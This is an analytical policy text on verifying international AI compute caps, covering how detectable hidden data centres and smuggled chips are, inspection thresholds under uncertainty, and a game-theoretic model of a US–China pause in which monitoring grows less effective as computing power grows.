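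Nobody can measure the error rates of monitoring devices that do not exist yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for example, proposes a device to monitor all the data entering or leaving a group of AI chips, and estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. An agreement signed before then would have to rely mainly on inspectors, informants and spies, whose error rates are especially hard to measure.

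The power-use test of Kimpson and colleagues is an exception, although its error rates come from simulations and it needs power readings from the site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that a well-resourced state could probably defeat attempts to classify what its chips are doing from outside measurements such as power use. A detection rate therefore means little unless it was measured against serious attempts to evade the detector. Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran five rounds of attack and defence on a detector that uses only routine chip readings.

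Memory errors in chips are one source of false alarms with a measured rate. An inspector can check a declared task by running it again and comparing the results, but a memory error can make them differ. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to about thirty such errors per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about two a month, and the inspector could resolve any resulting mismatch by repeating the calculation.

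The chance that a whistleblower reports a violation depends on how many people know about it. Suppose that each of them has a 0.1% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. A project known to 1,000 people would have a 63% chance of exposure within a year, and one known to 50 people a 5% chance. The 0.1% is an assumption. Rewards would probably make each person more likely to report, but they would also encourage false allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that can be independently confirmed.

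Published detection times are also scarce. Baker and colleagues estimate that checking declarations several times as often usually lets an inspector detect violations several times faster, for a roughly proportional increase in cost. Detecting a violation a few hours sooner helps little if governments then take days to discuss the finding.

### How small a hidden site can be

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection gets harder as a data centre shrinks. They measured size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. They combined public data on cooling equipment, buildings and electricity use with results from an existing program that looks for data centres in satellite images, but did not search for hidden sites themselves.

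A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about ten megawatts of heat and needs large cooling towers, although the chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. If every undisguised data centre with this many chips has one, finding a tower on a building in that size range has a likelihood ratio of about 33. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a shipping container and uses a kind of air-conditioning unit found on 43% of US commercial buildings, so finding such a unit has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.3.

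The satellite program found every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that unconcealed sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to find below that size.

That limit is approximate. The four missed sites had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the results do not show whether sites between 3.2 and ten megawatts would be detected. Missing all four is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 50% for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false alarm rate for the program and acknowledge that their limit relies on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

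The next table shows how long a site of each size would need for a forbidden training run, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example of a declared data centre.

| H100-equivalents | Detectable without concealment? | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^25 | Time for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No distinctive outward sign | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
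| 1,000 | Hard to distinguish | 1 month | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 3 days | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | Mostly | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

With a cap of 10^26 operations, a violator that wants to exceed it within a year needs a site large enough for satellites to find, unless the site is disguised. With a cap of 10^24, the violator needs a site only a hundredth of that size.

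Concealment weakens even the more reassuring case. Koopmanschap and Barten write that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that an operator actively conceals, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe the uncertainty about concealment as large and give no probability.

### Counting chips instead

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets its cap at 10^24 operations. It also bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Satellites can reliably find only clusters at least about 600 times that size, so the inspector would have to trace the chips.

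Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracing chips to searching for data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, which makes the supply easier to monitor, and distributed training may allow several smaller data centres to work as one. But chips that have already left the recorded supply chain are a problem for tracing. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 was about 3% of the world's stock.

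*AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, assumes that governments could do better. It imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare their chips and inspect each other's data centres. Within a year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power (Hamamoto, *What Is AI 2040?*, 2026). Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two sides could find 98.5% of chips. He reports the project's estimate that a country using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

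Even 1% of the world's compute would be enough to break a training cap. According to Hamamoto, 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's total in the scenario, so 1% is 2.8 million. A violator that could run them all as a single cluster would reach 10^27 operations, the highest of the proposed caps, in about ten days. Breaking a cap is much easier than overtaking rivals that openly use the other 99%, so the breakout time depends on which of the two the parties want to prevent.

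### Limits on research

A fixed cap also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the size of site an inspector needs to find would shrink from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 1,000 in about two years. The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as training.

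Evidence of forbidden research is much weaker. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, and the draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

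Evidence may be better at later stages of research. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers may need more chips to find out which ideas are useful. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, which makes interviews and whistleblower programmes more practical. But AI systems may soon do much of this work, and they are easier to copy and hide than human researchers.

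Scher lists 28 possible measures, including automated code review, interviews and tests for unexplained gains in a model's abilities. Any of these could cause a false alarm when permitted work resembles forbidden work. An unexpected improvement, for example, might come from better data that the developer was allowed to use. Scher ranks the measures by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits but gives no error rates. Scher also guesses that a ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, mostly because people would obey the law. That would lower the inspector's prior that any one researcher is violating the ban, but a few violators could still matter.

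### When signals share a cause

An inspector with several weak sources will want to combine them. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. That is a good reason to use both, but the two sources can still be correlated among parties that comply, because a single cause can affect both.

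Suppose an inspector screens industrial sites for a steady ten-megawatt load and for large cooling equipment. A hidden data centre shows the load 90% of the time and the cooling equipment 80% of the time. One compliant site in ten is a cryptocurrency mine, which shows each sign as often as a hidden data centre does. The other compliant sites show the load 10% of the time and the cooling equipment 5% of the time.

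Across all compliant sites, the load appears 18% of the time and the cooling equipment 12.5% of the time. The likelihood ratios are therefore 5 and 6.4, and multiplying them gives 32. But most compliant sites that show both signs are mines. If the signs are independent within each kind of site, the joint likelihood ratio is

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.72 / 0.0765 ≈ 9.4.

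With a 5% prior, the probability of a violation is 33%, whereas multiplying the two ratios would have given 63%.

Observing more signs that cryptocurrency mines share with data centres would hardly help. A tenth of compliant sites look exactly like violators by these signs, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, however many signs the inspector observes. The inspector needs evidence that separates AI chips from mining equipment, such as purchase records or a site visit. Mines are common enough for this to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 in the United States alone, with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts.

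Misses can share a cause too. Two methods that each miss half of all hidden sites will together miss only a quarter if their misses are independent, but they will still miss half if both fail on the same well-concealed sites. Human analysts can create a similar dependence when they use other sources to decide where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check on permits and company publications. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts find sites partly through news reports, and TechSpot reports that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news coverage, rumour or database. An analyst who relies on such leads may never look closely at images of those sites.

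### What would trigger a response

Current proposals say more about what an inspector could do with ambiguous evidence than about how strong the evidence must be. Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe steps:

1. Ask the inspected party for an explanation.
2. Investigate the suspicious site or activity more intensively.
3. Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows.
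4. In extreme cases, demand that the party switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
5. Apply part of a penalty, or apply it with some probability.

The last step is meant for a violator that splits one serious violation into many ambiguous ones. Switching off declared chips would stop a violation that uses them, but not one at a hidden site.

The second step could follow automatically from an anomaly. Nuclear inspectors already respond to some ambiguous findings by measuring a facility's whole stock again, although this takes time and money. An automatic rule would also spare governments from making an accusation before an inspection. That may be important because, as Scher notes, no state has ever used its power under the Chemical Weapons Convention to request a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Six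 of the eight sets of AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. The inspector would then need to prove only the refusal, which is much easier than proving what is inside the building.

The draft treaty would put the agreement under an Executive Council with the United States and China as its first members, so if one suspected the other, the suspected state would sit on the council. The draft also supports each country's own verification of compliance. Its responses begin with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting a dangerous project, but its main text does not specify how much evidence each step requires. It does acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and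 building superintelligence themselves.

The draft also considers the objection that a country with existing chips could break out too quickly for others to stop it. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain might extend the breakout time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of current AI. The draft would preserve the chips and rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules.

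### The suspicious site, with ranges

Without measured error rates, an inspector should use ranges instead of the single figures given so far for the suspicious industrial site. The ranges below are still judgements, but they show which decisions depend on the exact figures.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of the power draw | 1.5 | 3 |
| Likelihood ratio of the gap in chip records | 2 | 4 |
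| Likelihood ratio of the informant's report | 1 | 5 |
| Prior probability of a violation | 1% | 10% |
| Harm of a miss, as a multiple of the harm of a false response | 3 | 30 |
| Chance that a response works | 50% | 100% |

The low value for the informant allows for the possibility that the informant is repeating a rumour. Together, the three signs have a likelihood ratio between 3 and 60, and the probability of a violation is between 3% and 87%. The cost rule gives a threshold for a full response between 3% and 40%. These ranges overlap so much that the evidence does not determine whether to respond fully.

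A site visit is justified at a much lower probability of violation than a full response. If a visit does 2% as much harm to a complying party as a full response does, its threshold is between 0.07% and 1.3%. Even the lowest estimate of the probability of a violation is above that range, so governments that disagree about every input in the table should still agree to send inspectors.

The visit could then settle most of the disagreement. Suppose its result is correct 99% of the time. If the inspectors find a hidden data centre, the probability of a violation is at least 75%, well above the highest threshold for a full response. If they find nothing, the probability is at most about 6%. Only a government that considered a miss at least 15 times as harmful as a false response could still want to act, and that government would probably do better to ask for a second visit.

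All this assumes that the visit happens soon enough. A ten-megawatt site could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about a month. If governments need two months to arrange a visit and respond, they cannot stop that run, however good the evidence. A run of 10^26 operations would take the same site nine and a half months, which leaves time for a visit if the inspector notices the site early. TechSpot reports that estimates of a site's capacity based on its cooling equipment can be off by a factor of two, so the run might finish in half the expected time.

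## A model of an AI pause with a shrinking response window

If the world keeps making AI chips during a pause in AI development, a secret programme that starts later has more computing power, so its breakout time is shorter. Even an inspector that knew the breakout time exactly at the start of an agreement could therefore not rely on that figure two years later. Gan builds this effect into a game between two countries and calculates how long a pause can last before monitoring it costs more than it is worth.

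### The proposal behind the numbers

The model is meant to test agreements like Plan A, the US–Chinese deal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The two countries make the deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They keep developing AI together at first, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. According to Astral Codex Ten, these systems would spend the pause working on AI alignment inside secured data centres.

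Several of Gan's inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. For illustration, it also assumes that AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, and that the chance of an AI takeover would be 75% if nobody slowed down. These figures are the forecasters' judgements, not taken from a data set.

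The model's pause lasts 36 months and begins at the start of those 18 months of rapid progress, whereas Plan A's pause lasts about five years and begins near the end of that period. The dates below therefore illustrate how such a pause could fail but do not forecast when Plan A would fail.

### Why a later start is faster

The follower begins six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done:

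follower's monthly progress = own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap.

At first, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, diffusion contributes less as the gap narrows, so most of the remaining progress has to come from the follower's own slow research. This is why closing a six-month gap takes 12 months.

If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but installed computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so the speed at which each country could do research doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating at month 24 can do research four times as fast as it could when the pause began, and it catches up in 5.74 months, even though the leader appeared to be as far ahead as ever when the cheating started.

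### The game

Each country chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. The table shows one country's payoffs, which are the same for both.

| | Other country pauses | Other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out and takes all of it. The probability of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while a successful breakout gives the country that advances 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0.

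Monitoring produces findings against a violator at an average rate of *m* per month and costs each country 27*m*. If a finding arrives within the response window *w*, the other country can restart its own programme, in which case both race again and each gets a payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the violator gets 3.2 and the other country gets 0.6.

The threat to restart is credible because 1.0 is more than 0.6. In general, it requires

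(1 − p₂)χZ > c − d + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left side is the control that the country regains by restarting. Here χ is its share of control in a race, Z is the value of control, and p₂ is the probability of catastrophe when both countries advance. The right side is the extra cost of advancing (*c*) over pausing (*d*), plus the added risk to survival, where Y is the value of survival and p₁ is the probability of catastrophe when one country advances. In the example, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8.

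The chance of at least one finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A violator expects 1.0 plus a further 2.2 if no finding arrives, so it prefers to comply when

1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, or m ≥ 0.383/w.

Each country must also prefer a monitored pause to an open race. That requires 2.5 − 27*m* ≥ 1.0, so *m* can be at most 0.0556, or about one finding every 18 months. The two limits are equal when the window is 6.89 months.

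| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from a monitored pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but both countries would prefer racing to a pause with the monitoring required. With a two-month response lag, the window at month 12 is 6.61 months, which is already too short.

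Cooperation before month 18.9 is possible but not guaranteed. If each country expects the other to advance, both will advance, no matter how good the monitoring is.

### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

In this game, a 32% chance of a timely finding is enough to deter a violation, because a violator gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other country catches it. At the start of the pause, when the response window is 12 months, this threshold is met even if a violation takes 31 months on average to find.

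The same figure means that a country that tried to break out would succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted breakouts to fail nine times in ten would need findings at a rate of 2.303/*w*, six times the rate that deterrence requires. At the start of the pause, the cost of monitoring at that rate would be 5.2 for each country, but each gains only 1.5 from cooperation. The highest rate that either would accept at that point gives a 49% chance of timely detection. For a 90% chance to be worthwhile to both countries, the cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 71% at the start and by 86% at month 24.

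An agreement therefore has to state which standard it is meant to meet. The deterrence standard is adequate against a rival that weighs gains and losses as assumed in the model. It gives little protection against a determined violator, but in this game better detection would not give much more, because a restart is worth only 0.4 more than waiting. A restart leads to a dangerous race and does not stop the secret programme. Aiming for assurance makes more sense if the inspector has a response that would stop a violation.

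### What moves the date

| Change from the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Response lag of one month | 14.8 |
| Response lag of two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Rapid progress takes 36 months at full speed, not 18 | 19.1 |
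| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. The game no longer applies after that, because the 36-month pause would end before a violator could catch up.

Gan assumes that verified safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe during mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6. The higher payoff makes breaking out less tempting and makes both countries willing to pay more for monitoring.

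Cooperation ends sooner when the rivals are more alike. If the follower keeps its six-month lag but does more of its own research, relying on diffusion for only 61% of its initial progress, cooperation lasts until month 8.0. At 41%, it lasts until month 2.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no diffusion initially needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so an agreement is impossible at the original monitoring cost. Halving that cost would make an agreement possible, but only for about five months.

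If the two countries have equal capabilities, the model needs a different definition of a breakout, because any secret advance puts the violator ahead at once. Suppose a breakout succeeds only if the violator advances as far as a full-speed programme would in the first 12 months of rapid progress. Cooperation can then last until month 12.4. If six months' worth of progress is enough, cooperation cannot begin.

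### Adding false findings

Every finding in the game is true, but Gan lists false findings among the complications a fuller model would need. Real audits will make mistakes. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose checking logs of how AI companies use their chips, and argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. An inspector could mistake such an error for a violation, though the 6% figure is not a rate of false findings.

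The following extension is not part of Gan's paper. Suppose that a complier has a probability φ of facing a false finding that restarts the race. Its expected payoff before monitoring costs falls to 2.5 − 1.5φ. A violator still expects 3.2 − 2.2D, where D is its chance of facing a restart in time. It prefers to comply if

D ≥ (0.7 + 1.5φ)/2.2.

At φ = 10%, the required detection probability rises from 32% to about 39%. This threshold comes from the indifference condition in Avenhaus and Zamir's one-period game, with φ as the false alarm probability α and D as the detection probability 1 − β. A restart harms a complier as much as a violator caught in time, so the penalties *b* and *h* in that game are both about 2.1 times the gain from a breakout.

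False findings also make cooperation less valuable, so the countries will pay less for monitoring. If φ is 10% and false findings never hit a violator, the whole 39% has to come from true findings, and cooperation lasts only until about month 8. If false findings would hit violators as often as compliers, the extra seven points come from false findings, and cooperation lasts until about month 16.

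Checking a finding before restarting would reduce φ but use up part of the window. Suppose a month of checking cut φ from 10% to 1%. In the first case, the last possible month would move from about month 8 to month 14, so the check would clearly be worthwhile. In the second, it would move from about month 16 to month 14.5, so skipping the check would be slightly better for the countries.

### What this means for the threshold

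The shrinking window also limits how much evidence the inspector can collect. Suppose 12 months of readings would put the compliance and violation curves two standard deviations apart, and this distance is proportional to the square root of the window's length. The next table gives the test that just deters a violation at each date, assuming no response lag and ignoring monitoring costs.

| Month of the pause | Distance between the curves | False finding probability φ | Detection probability D | Likelihood ratio at the cut-off | Prior needed to justify a restart at the cut-off |
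|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.7% | 32% | 19 | 17% |
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.6% | 33% | 9 | 30% |
| 24 | 1.4 | 3.7% | 34% | 4.5 | 45% |

The evidence needed for a response falls by about three quarters in two years. The earlier thresholds fell because there was a deadline for responding to one suspected violation, but this one falls because each new violation would have a shorter response window than the last. The signs at the suspicious industrial site, with a likelihood ratio of 30, would trigger a restart at all three dates. Without the informant, the ratio is 6, which would be enough only at month 24.

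A mistaken restart lowers a country's payoff by 1.5, because it replaces mutual restraint with a race, while a justified restart raises it by 0.4. By the cost rule, a government should restart only if it is at least 79% sure of a violation, and this threshold does not fall as the pause goes on. A government with a 5% prior would not want to restart at any of the three cut-offs (last column). As the pause continues, deterrence requires the government to act on weaker evidence, so deterrence depends more and more on a commitment made in advance.

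### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, but the results are sensitive to the payoffs. In the simulations behind the model, the probability of a catastrophe is 2.3% if both countries pause for 36 months and 80% if they race from the start. If the game uses those risks, a leader that discovered a breakout in the first few months would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so no amount of evidence would lead it to restart. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the leader's threat to restart to be credible, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4.

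The main example also fixes the leader's window for a breakout at 12 months, although a secret programme in the leading country would benefit from growing computing power too. If the leader's window shrinks in the same way, and a gain of 12 months' full-speed progress is decisive, the last possible month falls from 18.9 to 12.4. Discounting would make all these dates earlier, because a violator would care less about a finding that came late.

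The most questionable assumption is that a country loses its strategic position once its rival passes the frozen frontier. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months. But once the leader restarts, it finishes the 18-month stage first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The breakout therefore matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to coerce the leader or sabotage its data centres. If only finishing the stage first matters, the inspector has no successful breakout by this follower to prevent.

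A secret programme might also have less computing power than the model assumes. Under Plan A, inspectors would watch nearly all chips. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. If a violator could use only a fixed stock of hidden chips, a programme started at month 24 would take as long as one started on the first day, and the window would stop shrinking. Better algorithms could still shorten the window, particularly since Plan A would make AI research public.

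Hidden chips with half a percent of the world's computing power may be enough for a follower to catch up with a frozen leader. In the main example, the follower's research is equivalent to only 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If the leader has half of the world's total, the hidden chips equal 1% of the leader's, which would let the follower do research at about three quarters of its speed in that example. Gan calculates that a follower at three quarters speed catches up in 13.5 months. Astral Codex Ten's reported estimate of more than a decade was for gaining a decisive advantage, which is much harder than catching up.

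Plan A lets computing power grow but tries to ensure that the countries would destroy much of it if the deal collapsed. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where neither could easily defend them against the other. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its data centres before the other could seize them, and both would return to smaller agreed reserves of chips. The resulting race should be slower and safer, which also makes it a milder punishment. If the arrangement reduced the probability of catastrophe in a race from 40% to 30% and changed nothing else in Gan's game, a caught violator would get 1.3 instead of 1.0, and cooperation would last only until about month 6.
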